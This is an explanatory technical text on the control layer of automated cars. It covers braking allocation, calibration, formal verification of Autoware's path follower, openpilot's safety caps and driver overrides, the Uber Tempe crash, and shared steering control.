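Control software commonly plans one signed acceleration and chooses the actuator in a later step. Autoware.Auto's stated reason is that a car is not generally expected to apply the accelerator and brake at the same time. On an electric car, the motor normally brakes first because it returns energy to the battery. In the worked example, braking with 3,180 N at 25 m/s produces about 80 kW. If the motor and battery can absorb only 60 kW, the motor supplies 2,400 N and the friction brakes supply the remaining 780 N. Below roughly 18 m/s, the motor could supply the full 3,180 N if its torque limit allows. When the battery is full or the car must stop hard, the friction brakes do more of the braking.

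A combustion engine also slows the car when the throttle closes. Pitschi and colleagues subtract this engine drag from the force they request from the brakes. Because the drag acts only on their car's rear wheels, they also adjust how the brake force is split between the axles to keep the overall balance constant. They use throttle and brake together only when the driven wheels spin, because the brakes can cut the torque at the wheels much faster than the turbocharged engine can.

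A poor rule for switching between throttle and brake makes the ride unpleasant. In Wang and colleagues' simulations, a widely used PID controller alternated between full throttle and full brake, with about 43 brake switches a minute. Designers can leave a small band around zero force in which the car coasts, so that slight errors don't trigger a switch.

#### Calibration tables

To convert a force or acceleration into a throttle position or brake pressure, the control layer often uses a calibration table built from measurements of the car. The table in Wang and colleagues' vehicle model gives the steady acceleration on a flat road for 161 speeds and 21 throttle positions, and software interpolates between the entries. A speed controller uses such a table in reverse, finding the throttle position that gives the desired acceleration at the current speed.

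Pitschi and colleagues use a similar table to convert engine speed and torque into throttle. They calculate brake pressure from the dimensions of the brakes and the friction of the pads. Neither conversion stays accurate for long on a race car, because engine torque varies with air temperature and turbocharger pressure, and the friction of the carbon-ceramic discs depends on their temperature, which has to reach about 450 °C. An extra PID controller on the throttle therefore compares the measured acceleration with the target. Ordinary road cars vary less, but passengers, luggage and worn brakes have a similar effect.

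### Where a neural network fits

Neural networks can handle different amounts of this chain, but most driving networks stop after planning a trajectory. Of the 17 driving models that *Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026) compares in CARLA, 16 output a trajectory and one outputs control commands. For the planners it newly tests, a standard tracking controller turns the trajectory into throttle, brake and steering commands, so their scores measure the network and the controller together.

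Huang and colleagues place the boundary one step later. Their network outputs a curvature and a speed, which the bicycle model and a PID controller turn into commands. They chose these outputs because the same raw steering command produces different paths on cars with different wheelbases, steering ratios and delays. To move from the simulator to the van, they had to change only the wheelbase, maximum wheel angle and three PID gains in the control layer. They report that tuning the gains took about ten minutes of test driving. The van then followed other vehicles, avoided obstacles and handled stop signs without any real-world training data, under a 15 km/h limit in initial testing.

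In simulation, though, the interface roughly halved the distance the networks travelled. Late in training, three networks that gave their own throttle and steering commands travelled 236 to 320 metres per attempt, while versions that used curvature and speed travelled 122 to 151 metres. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to the PID controller, which they say could not reproduce the networks' finest manoeuvres.

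openpilot has moved its boundary over time. Its network used to predict where a human would drive, and an MPC planner then worked out how to get there from the car's current position. *openpilot 0.10* removed MPC entirely for steering, and also for speed in its Experimental mode, so the network now plans that transition itself. The conversion into a torque or angle that a particular car accepts remains outside the network. *openpilot 0.11* also trains the network with simulated lag and with random errors in steering, accelerator and brake, so that it learns to drive a car that responds imperfectly.

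A network that outputs throttle, brake and steering commands directly leaves the fewest parts to tune. However, what it learns is tied to how one car responds, and engineers lose the planned path they could inspect to help them tell whether an error came from the plan or from how the car followed it. The actuators' own control units still operate, and the designer can still limit the commands before they reach those units.

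#### Training through the controller

Training normally ends at the planned path. The software compares the network's path with an expert driver's and adjusts the network to reduce the difference, but nothing the car does afterwards affects the result. Wang and colleagues' system, called DIVA, extends training to the car's motion. It works in four steps:

1. One part of the network plans a route and a target speed, and a second part turns these into steering and pedal commands for the next two seconds.
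2. A mathematical model of the car applies those commands 20 times a second. It includes the limits on how fast each actuator can move, the lag of the motor and brakes, the acceleration table and sideways tyre slip.
3. The software compares the resulting positions, headings and speeds with the expert's.
4. Because every part of the model has a usable slope, the software can calculate how a small change in each command would have changed the motion, and it adjusts the network accordingly.

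Copying the expert's commands directly would be simpler, but the recordings contain only four commands a second, so they miss much of what the expert did in between. In a test on 52 difficult routes, copying produced the steering commands closest to the expert's, but the driving score fell from 69.3 to 62.0. Small errors add up once the car is moving, so a network can match the expert's commands closely and still drive worse.

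Across all 220 simulated routes, DIVA scored 86.7, compared with 83.8 for the same planner with a conventional PID controller. DIVA reduced average jerk, the rate of change of acceleration, by 47% and brake switches by 64%. Most of the gain in score came from the 52 difficult routes. On the rest, the two were almost level, at 92.1 and 91.2. But DIVA was worse at giving way, succeeding 40% of the time against 50% for the PID controller.

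The quality of the car model affected smoothness more than the driving score. When Wang and colleagues trained with a plain bicycle model instead, the score on the difficult routes hardly changed, but jerk rose by half. Letting the motion errors adjust the planner at full strength also worsened the results, so they reduced that influence to a tenth. Training through the controller is promising, but all these results come from simulation, where the car model closely matched the simulated car. A real car with worn tyres will match its model less well.

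### How faults look in the data

Engineers can find many control faults by plotting three lines against time: the target, the command and the measured response.

With a **delay**, the response has the right shape but arrives late. The size of the delay is how far the measured line has to be shifted back to overlap the command. At 25 m/s, a 0.2-second delay makes the car start to turn 5 metres late. It would enter the 400 m bend pointing about 0.7 degrees too far outwards and drifting off its path at about 0.3 metres a second. A steering rule with high gains then overcorrects, and the car weaves.

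In *openpilot 0.9.9*, steering delay includes the computer's processing time, the steering motor's delay and the time the car takes to respond. The delay differs even between two cars of the same model, so the release began estimating it while the car drives. The estimate ran only in the background until the next release used it.

During **saturation**, a command stays at its limit while the error persists or grows. A sluggish response can look similar, but the command is below its limit. In one test by Pitschi and colleagues on the Yas Marina Formula 1 circuit in Abu Dhabi, the acceleration target jumped, but the measured acceleration took two seconds to build up. The throttle was below its limit, so the cause was the slow turbocharged engine. Higher gains would have made the response faster but caused overshoot and oscillation.

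**Integral windup** often follows saturation. Suppose a loaded van on a steep hill stays 5 m/s below its target speed for ten seconds with the throttle fully open. With the integral gain of 0.05 that Huang and colleagues used in simulation, the integral term grows by 2.5, and a command of 1 is full throttle. When the van reaches its target speed after the crest, the integral term still holds the throttle fully open. With their proportional gain of 0.5, the throttle may not start to close until the van is almost 3 m/s too fast. Windup appears in the data as a command that stays at its limit well after the error has changed sign. Huang and colleagues prevent this by capping the integral term, and other designs stop adding to it while an actuator is at its limit.

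Windup can also occur when one controller overrides another. Pitschi and colleagues' anti-lock system releases brake pressure when a wheel begins to lock. Deceleration then falls short of the target, so the integral terms earlier in the chain increase the requested pressure. To break this cycle, the anti-lock system disregards that request and sets the pressure to a fraction of its value when the system first intervened.

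**Wrong calibration** causes a steady error rather than a delayed one. If the control layer assumes a 15:1 steering ratio and the true ratio is 16:1, the 6-degree request produces a curve with a radius of about 427 m instead of 400 m. The car runs wide in every bend, in proportion to the sharpness of the bend. A steering sensor with the wrong zero point pulls the car to the same side even on a straight road. Feedback may correct either error enough that passengers don't notice it, but the steady correction is still visible in the command.

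Speed and turning rate alone are often not enough to identify the cause. Extra mass, a weak motor and an uphill slope all reduce acceleration, and Wang and colleagues' software combines them into one estimated disturbance, which is enough to correct the car but not to tell a mechanic what to repair. With a simulated steering offset, the estimate settled within a quarter of a second and kept the car in its lane, while controllers without it left the lane and crashed. The method also could not estimate tyre grip, which affects speed and turning rate only briefly, when the tyres reach their limit.

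### Proving that Autoware's controller follows its path

Tests and plots cover only the situations someone has tried. Ishii set out to prove that Autoware's path-following controller, which uses pure pursuit for steering and PID for speed, keeps the vehicle close to its target under stated conditions. The code is too complicated for a direct proof, so Ishii proved properties of a simpler model with KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about systems that combine software steps with continuous motion.

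The model follows a single waypoint. At each step its controller may choose any curvature $\kappa$ and acceleration that satisfy certain constraints. The main constraint on steering is

$$\left|\frac{\kappa(x^2+y^2-\varepsilon^2)}{2}-y\right|<\varepsilon,$$

where $(x, y)$ is the waypoint's position relative to the car and $\varepsilon$ is the permitted position error. If $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero, this becomes the pure pursuit formula, so the constraint describes a band around the pure pursuit arc. Another constraint requires enough remaining distance to reach the target speed range.

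Ishii proved that if the car starts within this model's constraints and every later command respects them, the car always stays inside the band, and its speed is in the target range whenever it is within $\varepsilon$ of the waypoint. Ishii also proved that from any state that meets the constraints, if the car is moving and the waypoint lies ahead, some sequence of commands will bring it to the waypoint at an acceptable speed. This does not show that Autoware will choose such a sequence.

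The proof assumes that the vehicle moves according to a bicycle model without tyre slip, its position is known accurately, commands take effect at once and control steps are limited in length. Neither result concerns collisions. In the checks on Autoware, Ishii limited steps to 0.03 seconds and acceleration to between −1.5 and +1.5 m/s², so the worked example's braking at 2 m/s² would exceed the acceleration limits.

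Runtime monitoring checks whether the real software's commands meet the model's constraints. Ishii modified Autoware to record its waypoints and the car's state, then generated 163 driving tasks on a map of Shinjuku, Tokyo. Each task ran in a simple simulator and in AWSIM, which has a more detailed physics engine. A script then divided the recordings into thousands of short stretches, each ending around the time the car should reach a waypoint. The table gives the results for a permitted error of 0.2 m in position and 0.8 m/s in speed.

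| Result for each stretch | Simple simulator | AWSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Starting conditions not met | 9.4% | 11.2% |
| Constraints held, target reached | 83.9% | 77.3% |
| Constraints held, target missed | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Constraint broken, target reached | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| Constraint broken, target missed | 5.7% | 10.3% |

The car always reached its target when it met every constraint, at this accuracy and every other that Ishii tried. When it broke a constraint, it also missed the target in 84% of cases in the simple simulator and 90% in AWSIM, so a broken constraint would be a useful warning. With a permitted position error of 5 cm, the share of stretches where the car met every constraint and reached the target fell to 64% in the simple simulator and 44% in AWSIM.

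The AWSIM results are stronger evidence, because the simple simulator uses a bicycle model and so shares the proof's main assumption. But 19 of the 163 AWSIM tasks failed without leaving a recording, against 7 in the simple simulator, and the percentages exclude those runs. Failures tended to occur in turns tighter than about 5 metres in radius, and Ishii had not found their cause. The monitoring also took place after each run. Ishii considers it light enough to run while the car is driving, but left using it to intervene for future work.

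## Limiting the commands and letting the driver override them

Ishii's monitor worked on recordings after the drive, too late to stop a bad command. A car on the road needs checks between the controller and the actuators that act on every request for steering, drive or braking. Most of these checks are simple. They limit the size and rate of change of commands, block commands until certain conditions hold, resolve conflicts between functions that use the same brakes, and let the driver override the system.

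comma's openpilot is a good example because anyone can read its code. comma's *Safety* page sets two main requirements. The driver must always be able to retake manual control at once, by pressing the brake pedal or the cancel button. The car must also not change its path too quickly for the driver to react safely. Both requirements assume a driver who is paying attention, as Level 2 does.

### Caps on speed control

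In 2018 comma limited openpilot to 2 m/s² of acceleration and 3.5 m/s² of braking. The current *Safety* page gives no such figures and refers to ISO 15622, the international standard for adaptive cruise control. That standard also limits braking jerk, the rate at which braking builds up. According to batpilot's *hyundai longitudinal tuning*, which documents a modified version of openpilot, the limit is 5 m/s³ at speeds below 5 m/s and falls to 2.5 m/s³ above 20 m/s.

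These are gentle limits. In the earlier example, the car is doing 100 km/h and the stationary lorry is 100 metres ahead. At 3.5 m/s² the car needs 110 metres to stop, so it hits the lorry at about 30 km/h even if it brakes at the cap immediately. If the braking builds up at 2.5 m/s³, it takes 1.4 seconds to reach the cap, and the car hits the lorry at just over 50 km/h. Braking at 8 m/s² would stop the car in 48 metres, but braking that hard has to come from the driver or a separate emergency braking function. The cap reduces the danger of false braking. If the car brakes by mistake on a motorway with nothing ahead, the driver behind has a fair chance of coping with 3.5 m/s² and much less chance of coping with 8 m/s².

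### Caps on steering

A steering cap has to depend on speed, because the same wheel angle produces far more sideways acceleration in a fast car. With the bicycle model, the largest wheel angle that keeps sideways acceleration below $a_{\max}$ is

$$\delta_{\max} = \arctan\left(\frac{L\,a_{\max}}{v^2}\right).$$

For a car with a 2.8 m wheelbase, a lateral acceleration cap of 3 m/s² limits the front wheels to 4.8 degrees at 10 m/s but only 0.77 degrees at 25 m/s. With a 15:1 steering ratio, the steering wheel can turn 72 degrees at the lower speed and less than 12 at the higher one. A fixed angle limit loose enough for a street corner would therefore allow far too much steering on a motorway. A wrong speed reading is dangerous for the same reason. If the check receives 5 m/s when the car is travelling at 25 m/s, it allows about 25 times the proper curvature.

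UN Regulation 79 sets the steering rules for new vehicles in the countries that apply it. The UN Economic Commission for Europe's revision (UNECE, 2019) limits the sideways acceleration a car's lane-keeping system may produce to 3 m/s², and the sideways jerk, averaged over half a second, to 5 m/s³. For buses and heavy lorries, the acceleration limit is 2.5 m/s². An automated lane change may add at most 1 m/s² to the sideways acceleration the bend requires.

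The regulation also requires the maker to set the maximum lateral acceleration to at least 0.5 m/s² between 60 and 100 km/h, because a system that steers too little can't keep the car in its lane. The earlier bend with a 400 m radius needs 1.56 m/s² at 90 km/h, so a lane-keeping system could meet the regulation and still run wide there. If a front tyre starts to cross the line and the driver isn't steering, the system must keep assisting and warn the driver.

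openpilot takes its steering limits from the lane-keeping standard, ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2014), numbered ISO 11270, which leaves responsibility for safe operation with the driver. comma's 2018 rule was that even a completely wrong steering command must leave the driver at least one second before the car strays significantly from its path. The current page puts it differently: at the limits, the car needs 0.9 seconds to move one metre sideways.

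### One second of false steering

Suppose a fault demands the most steering the caps allow, on a straight road. With a cap on sideways acceleration alone, the car can go to 3 m/s² immediately, and in one second it moves

$$y = \tfrac{1}{2}\times 3\times 1^2 = 1.5\ \text{m}.$$

With a cap of 5 m/s³ on jerk as well, the acceleration takes 0.6 seconds to reach 3 m/s². In that time the car moves $5\times0.6^3/6 = 0.18$ m and reaches a sideways speed of 0.9 m/s. In the remaining 0.4 seconds it moves another $0.9\times0.4+\tfrac12\times3\times0.4^2 = 0.60$ m, for a total of 0.78 m.

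Regulation 79 averages the jerk over half a second, though, so the acceleration can jump straight to 2.5 m/s² and then to 3 m/s² half a second later without breaking the rule.

| How the false command builds up | Movement in 1 s | Sideways speed after 1 s | Time to move 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to 3 m/s² | 1.50 m | 3.0 m/s | 0.82 s |
| To 2.5 m/s², then 3 m/s² after 0.5 s | 1.31 m | 2.75 m/s | 0.88 s |
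| Steady rise at 5 m/s³, up to 3 m/s² | 0.78 m | 2.1 m/s | 1.10 s |

The middle row matches comma's 0.9 seconds. A designer who wants the protection in the bottom row has to cap the jerk at every step.

A car 1.85 m wide in the middle of a 3.5 m lane has about 0.82 m on each side. After one second, the steady rise leaves the car just inside the line, while the sudden command puts it almost 0.7 m into the next lane. Even with the steady rise, the car is by then moving sideways at 2.1 m/s. If the driver starts steering back at 3 m/s², the car drifts another 0.74 m before it stops moving sideways, which takes it over the line. To stay in the lane, the driver would have to start steering back within about 0.8 seconds of the fault. That seems feasible for drivers with their hands on the wheel, because they would feel it turning, but I doubt many people would manage it with their hands in their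 lap.

### A monitor separate from the driving software

To protect the driver, the caps must still work when the driving software fails. openpilot therefore enforces them on a separate small processor, the panda. Every command from the main computer has to pass through the panda to reach the car's internal network.

When the panda starts up with its safety firmware, it sends nothing until the software selects a safety mode, according to the documentation for *opendbc*, comma's library for communicating with cars. After that, a variable named "controls_allowed" determines whether the panda can send control messages. The variable becomes true when the driver turns on cruise control and false when the driver cancels it, according to *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, a post on comma's blog. While it is false, the panda blocks steering requests from the main computer. comma's 2018 rules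 also required openpilot to disengage when the driver unfastened the seat belt or opened the door.

Regulation 79 sets more conditions for engaging an automated lane-change feature, which must be off each time the driver starts the car. The driver can switch it on only on a road that is closed to pedestrians and cyclists, physically separates opposing traffic and has at least two lanes in the direction of travel. The car must confirm these conditions in at least two independent ways, so a map error alone shouldn't be enough to enable the feature on a country road.

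If the monitor were part of the driving software, one bug or frozen process could disable both the command and the check on it. A separate monitor is also easier to test thoroughly, because it is only a few hundred lines that compare numbers with limits, while nobody can test a neural network on every possible image. comma's automated tests cover each supported car variant and must run every line of the safety code. Static checks look for breaches of MISRA C, a set of coding rules for safety-related software, and comma tests those checks by introducing deliberate errors. Separation also lets the driving model change every few months while the monitor stays much the same. The separation matters for openpilot in particular because many people run modified versions. comma asks them to leave the safety code alone, or at least to keep its full test suite and pass it. Those who don't comply lose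 access to comma's servers.

comma's post goes further and states that none of openpilot's functional safety depends on the neural network or on anything else running on the main computer. This is true of the caps and of the brake pedal. But the same post makes an attentive driver its first principle, and the software that checks for attention is part of the code outside the panda. If that software fails, the panda goes on enforcing limits whose whole purpose is to give an attentive driver time.

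The monitor also has no data on where the road goes, so a gentle command can steer the car into a barrier without exceeding any limit. NVIDIA's *DriveWorks SDK Reference* describes a more sophisticated check, which derives limits on wheel angle and acceleration from a collision-avoidance model called Safety Force Field and classifies any command within them as safe. This check requires the positions of other vehicles. Unless it has its own sensing, it is subject to the same sensing errors it is meant to guard against.

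Blocking a command is safe only if the car can do without it. In the 400 m bend at 25 m/s, a car that suddenly loses its steering torque and continues straight drifts 0.78 m outwards in one second, as far as it would with the capped false command. comma tells developers in its post that in a Level 2 system "doing nothing is always a safe option", which is fair on a straight road but not in such a bend. comma accounted for this in its 2018 rules, which required at least one second of reaction time after a loss of steering in a turn. That second does not help if nobody is watching, so a Level 4 car needs a monitor that can switch to a second way of steering and stopping as well as block the first.

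### When several functions ask for the brakes

Braking requests can come from the driver's foot, adaptive cruise control, emergency braking and stability control within the same second. The car usually carries out the strongest one. If the requests are 1 m/s² from cruise control, 3 m/s² from the driver and 8 m/s² from emergency braking, the car brakes at 8 m/s². The anti-lock system acts last and can still lower the brake pressure.

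The rule works because braking too hard is usually a smaller mistake than not stopping. Steering has no similarly safe direction, so designers have to rank the steering functions in advance. If one function steers left around an obstacle and another steers right, choosing the larger request is arbitrary, and averaging the two sends the car into the obstacle. Warnings need a ranking too. A 2020 supplement to Regulation 79 gives the signal for emergency steering priority over the one for a routine correction, according to the history kept by GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations.

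The rule for which braking request takes priority belongs in the brake unit, because all the requests arrive there. A company that adds its own driving computer to a finished car can easily overlook this. The car's maker did not plan for a second source of braking commands, so the brake unit may have no rule for handling one.

### Cancel or yield

When the driver intervenes, the system can either switch off or yield temporarily and then resume. openpilot has used both approaches for the accelerator. Under comma's 2018 rules, pressing either pedal stopped all steering, drive and braking commands until the driver engaged the system again. In the later blog post, the brake still always switches the system off. The accelerator does too by default, but an optional setting lets the driver press it while the system stays on, because General Motors' Super Cruise and Tesla's Autopilot both allow this.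 The current *Safety* page lists only the brake pedal and the cancel button as ways to switch the system off.

Braking should cancel automated control, but pressing the accelerator should only override it temporarily. A driver who brakes has often seen something the system missed, so it makes sense to assume the system is wrong. A driver who accelerates may only want to close a gap or pass a lorry. If accelerating cancelled automated control, the driver would have to re-engage it many times an hour and would sooner or later believe it was on when it was off. After a temporary override, the system may resume when the driver thinks it is off, so the display has to show clearly whether the driver or the system is in control.

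openpilot lets the driver override its steering. comma's 2018 rules required that drivers be able to correct it with less than 3 newton-metres of extra torque at the steering wheel. On a wheel with a radius of 19 cm, that is a pull of about 16 newtons at the rim. Regulation 79 allows up to 50 newtons, roughly the weight of a 5 kg bag. Most adults can manage that with one hand but would notice it. UNECE's text lets a lane-change system stay in standby during an override provided the driver has priority, and requires that a single action turn off a lane-keeping system. Supplements from 2020 and 2021 allow testers to measure the override force with the car's own sensor or with an external device such as a steering robot.

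A light override force makes it easier for the driver to take over in an emergency, but it also lets a hand resting on the wheel steer the car unintentionally. Some assistive systems avoid a fixed threshold by continuously blending the driver's input with the system's.

#### One axis or both

A driver may override only the speed or only the steering, and the designer must decide whether the other stays automatic. In openpilot, pressing the brake turns off both. This gives the driver a simple rule to remember, which is that braking returns full control to them. However, a driver who touches the brake halfway round a bend also loses the steering assistance, when they may not yet be steering themselves.

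If braking cancelled only the speed control, lane centring would still steer the car round a bend. But a driver who braked for a stationary van would then have to steer against the lane centring to get past it. I think cancelling both is better in a hands-on system, because the driver's hands are already on the wheel. The case for this is weaker in a hands-off system, where lane centring should at least fade out over a second or two unless the driver is also turning the wheel.

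### Telling an intended input from an accidental one

Regulation 79 refers to a "deliberate action" by the driver, and a knee against the wheel is not deliberate. The simplest ways to filter out accidental inputs are to set a minimum force and a minimum duration. Designers can also require two actions to engage a system, because two are hard to perform by accident. Systems that correct lane drift must similarly work out whether the driver means to leave the lane. *Crash Avoidance Lane Departure Collisions* (2024), from the test organisation Euro NCAP, uses the term "Driver Intention Monitoring system" for a system that can do this and hold back unwanted interventions. The indicator is an obvious clue, but many drivers change lanes without using it.

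Ford has patented a more elaborate method. Perkins, Miller and Kelley (2018), in *Autonomous probability control*, start from cases such as a sleeping or drunk driver who bumps a pedal, or a child who knocks the wheel in the middle of a turn. Their method runs roughly as follows:

1. The computer predicts how likely the car is to deviate from its planned direction, position, speed and acceleration, given the route and nearby objects.
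2. When someone moves a control, it uses those predictions to estimate the probability that the person meant to drive.
3. If the estimate passes a threshold, the car can change between autonomous, semi-autonomous and manual control.

The computer may also take into account how alert and ready the driver is, how reliable its sensors are, and how great the danger is. The patent describes a design and gives no test results. The design is weak when only the driver knows the reason for an input. For example, a driver who swerves around a mattress that the sensors have missed makes a movement that the computer rates as unlikely. Perkins and colleagues adjust the probabilities only for objects the car has identified.

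The right override threshold depends on the level of automation. At Level 2 the driver is responsible throughout, so the system should treat almost any input as intended. An unnecessary handover does little harm if the driver is watching. In a Level 4 car the person in the driving seat may be asleep, and obeying an accidental nudge could be far worse than ignoring it. A vehicle without pedals or a steering wheel avoids the problem.

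### When the system may outrank the driver

Under Regulation 79, a driver who is actively steering can always override steering assistance, including emergency steering. Emergency steering may start only when it detects a risk of collision, must warn the driver, and may not take the car off the road or into another road user. It may not cross a lane marking except to return a drifting car to its lane. Where there is no marking, it may move the car at most 0.75 m sideways. Throughout the manoeuvre, the driver must be able to override it with a force of no more than 50 newtons on the steering wheel.

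Under Regulation 79, a driver who parks a car remotely with a key fob can stop it but cannot steer it or set its speed. The driver must stay within 6 metres of the car, and the car must stop immediately if the signal fails.

The best argument for letting a system override the driver is that drivers are sometimes incapacitated. A person who has fainted may still be pressing the accelerator. A 2022 amendment to Regulation 79 added a "risk mitigation function", which allows an automated emergency response when the driver is unresponsive. This is an easy case because an unconscious driver has no intention to override. A driver who presses the wrong pedal is a harder case, because they are awake and believe it is the right one. Limiting engine power for a second or two when there is a wall ahead would prevent some crashes, but it would occasionally hold back a driver who has good reason to move.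 The case for it is strongest at parking speeds, where a short delay rarely matters.

The argument for letting drivers override the system is that it will sometimes react to a false alarm. Any system that can overrule a person will at some point do so wrongly, and the driver is then the last safeguard. OICA and CLEPA, which represent carmakers and their suppliers, took this side in a May 2026 proposal on Regulation 79. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the proposal lets the driver override or deactivate the system at any time.

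### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 with Uber's experimental driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A paid operator sat behind the wheel. The accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) shows how rules meant to prevent false braking also prevented necessary braking.

Uber's engineers worried that the system would brake violently for things that weren't there. They defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s², or jerk beyond 5 m/s³, to avoid a collision. When the system detected one, it held back its braking for one second, which Uber called "action suppression". During that second, the system checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the operator could take over. The system didn't alert the operator when the second began.

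If the car could still avoid the crash within those two limits, it braked as hard as they allowed. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gently. It would therefore not brake hard merely to make an unavoidable collision less severe.

The XC90 came with its own emergency braking, but Uber's system switched it off whenever the car drove itself. Volvo and Uber said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and because the brake unit had no rule for choosing between the two systems' commands.

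The system first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded her past movement each time the label changed, so it never predicted her path correctly. The last stage went as follows:

| Seconds before impact | Speed | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 70 km/h | System plans to steer around an "unknown object" |
| 1.2 | 70 km/h | Steering around her is no longer possible; suppression begins |
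| 0.2 | 65 km/h | Suppression ends; alert sounds and system plans a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | 63 km/h | Operator takes the steering wheel |

The car had slowed slightly only because it was due to turn right at the next junction. The operator, who had been streaming a television programme on a phone, looked up about one second before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it. NTSB investigators estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond.

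The cap on jerk, the rate at which braking builds up, mattered at least as much as the one-second wait, which gets most of the attention in accounts of the crash. If the car had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, with jerk still limited to 5 m/s³, it would have hit her at about 56 km/h instead of 63, based on its recorded speed and distance. With a jerk limit of 20 m/s³ and the same 7 m/s² ceiling on deceleration, it would have hit her at a little under 40 km/h. A limit of 5 m/s³ is reasonable for lane keeping or comfortable braking, but in an emergency it means the brakes take 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s².

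Volvo simulated what its own system would have done, with 20 variations in how the woman walked. Emergency braking would have started 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided the collision in 17 of the 20, mostly by delaying the car long enough for her to get clear. In the other three, the car would have hit her at less than 16 km/h. Volvo assumed perfect sensors, and the car was travelling slightly faster than 69 km/h, the highest speed at which its pedestrian function was supposed to work. But Thatcham Research, a British test centre, repeated the crash on a track with a dummy and a bicycle, and a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

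The NTSB accepted that briefly delaying a manoeuvre can be reasonable in a system under development, since false alarms are expected. It objected to Uber combining this delay with decisions not to brake for an unavoidable crash and to disable the Volvo system without replacing all its functions. Each decision relied on the operator as the remaining safeguard, and Uber had recently cut the operators in each car from two to one.

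Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018 with different rules. It shortened the suppression period in stages and then removed it, raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³, and let the system brake hard even when braking could only reduce the force of a crash. It moved its radars to another frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. Engineers from the two companies gave the brake unit a rule for which system takes priority, depending on the circumstances. Uber also put a second person back in each car.

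Uber reported no increase in false hard braking after these changes. But by then its cars were driving no faster than 40 km/h, on a one-mile loop near its offices in Pittsburgh. The result is therefore weak evidence about the 72 km/h roads for which Uber had introduced the suppression.

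## Assistive control: combining the driver's input with the system's

An override determines whether the car follows the driver's command or the system's. Assistive steering often lets both commands act at once, and designs differ mainly in where they combine them.

In haptic (felt by touch) shared control, the driver and the system both act on the steering wheel or pedal. A motor pushes on the wheel the driver is holding, so the driver feels which way the system is steering. In input mixing, the computer combines the driver's signal with its own and sends the result to the road wheels. This suits steer-by-wire cars, in which no shaft joins the steering wheel to the road wheels.

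Where the inputs are combined also determines whether the driver or the automation has final authority. *A Review of Shared Control for Automated Vehicles* (Marcano, Díaz and colleagues, 2020) points out that a driver with haptic guidance can override the automation by pushing hard enough. With input mixing, the automation has final authority because the driver's signal reaches the road wheels only through the computer.

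### The pull on the wheel

Guidance usually behaves like a spring and a damper fixed to the system's preferred steering angle:

$$T = -K(\theta - \theta_s) - D(\dot\theta - \dot\theta_s).$$

Here $T$ is the torque the system applies, $\theta$ is the wheel's angle and $\theta_s$ is the angle that would follow the system's path. *Haptics based multi-level collaborative steering control for automated driving* (Nakade, Fuchs and colleagues, 2023) uses this form. The stiffness $K$ is the system's authority. If it doubles, the driver must push twice as hard to stay the same distance from the system's path. The damping $D$ resists fast movements and has no effect when the wheel and the system's target are both still.

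With a stiffness of 0.1 N·m per degree, a driver holding the wheel 20 degrees from the system's target angle must apply 2 N·m, or about 10.5 newtons at the rim of a wheel with a 19 cm radius. The force would reach Regulation 79's limit of 50 newtons only at 95 degrees. With a stiffness of 0.5 N·m per degree, it would reach the limit at 19 degrees.

Nakade and colleagues model the driver's arms as a spring and damper too, pulling towards the driver's own target $\theta_d$ with a stiffness $K_d$. If the forces from the tyres are ignored, the wheel comes to rest where the two springs balance:

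$$\theta = \frac{K_d\,\theta_d + K\,\theta_s}{K_d + K}.$$

Suppose the driver aims for 20 degrees left and the system for 10 degrees right. If both hold the wheel with equal stiffness, it settles at 5 degrees left. If the driver's stiffness rises to 0.5 N·m per degree against the system's 0.1, it settles at 15 degrees left. Drivers can therefore change how much influence they have over the wheel by tensing or relaxing their muscles, without pressing a button or reaching a threshold.

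The spring formula gives no help to a driver who is exactly on the system's line, even in a bend that takes steady effort. *Highly Automated Driving*, van Dintel's 2019 master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, used a controller that adds a share of the torque needed to follow the path. At 0% the driver does all the work. The thesis used the same controller at 100% to steer the car automatically and at a lower setting to guide the driver's hands, so whether such a system is assistive depends partly on how its maker tunes it.

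### Mixing the signals

The usual formula for input mixing is a weighted average,

$$u = (1-a)\,u_{\text{driver}} + a\,u_{\text{system}},$$

where $a$ runs from 0 (the driver alone) to 1 (the system alone). If the driver asks for 2 degrees left at the road wheels and the system for 1 degree right, $a = 0.5$ gives 0.5 degrees left. At $a = 0.8$ the result is 0.4 degrees *right*, roughly what the 400-metre bend in the earlier examples requires, while the driver is steering left. The sign changes at $a = 2/3$, where the car goes straight on and neither gets what they asked for.

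A mistake of this kind is harder to notice than a pull on the wheel, because blending produces no force for the driver to feel. In a steer-by-wire car, the designer has to add a separate motor to create that force. Averaging works best when the driver and system roughly agree and differ only in how much to steer.

Anyone comparing designs also needs to know whether the weight applies to the system's input or the driver's. Marcano and colleagues apply it to the system's, as this section does. Wang, Na and colleagues (2020), in *Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control*, apply it to the driver's, so in their formula a weight of 0.8 would turn the same two requests into 1.4 degrees left.

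### Adding inputs in a lane change

The computer can also add the two inputs together. Wu, Zhao and Yu (2025) apply this to speed control in *Shared Control for Vehicle Lane-Changing with Uncertain Driver Behaviors*, reasoning that a lane change depends largely on opening a suitable gap in front and behind. If the driver brakes at 1 m/s² and the system adds 0.5 m/s² of acceleration, the car brakes at 0.5 m/s².

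The simulated driver switches at random between two states, one in which the task is easy and one in which it is hard, and reacts differently to gaps and speeds in each. The system can't observe the state directly, so it uses an estimate that is sometimes wrong. The system is designed to stop disturbances from growing as they pass back through traffic, so when one car brakes, the car behind it should change speed by less.

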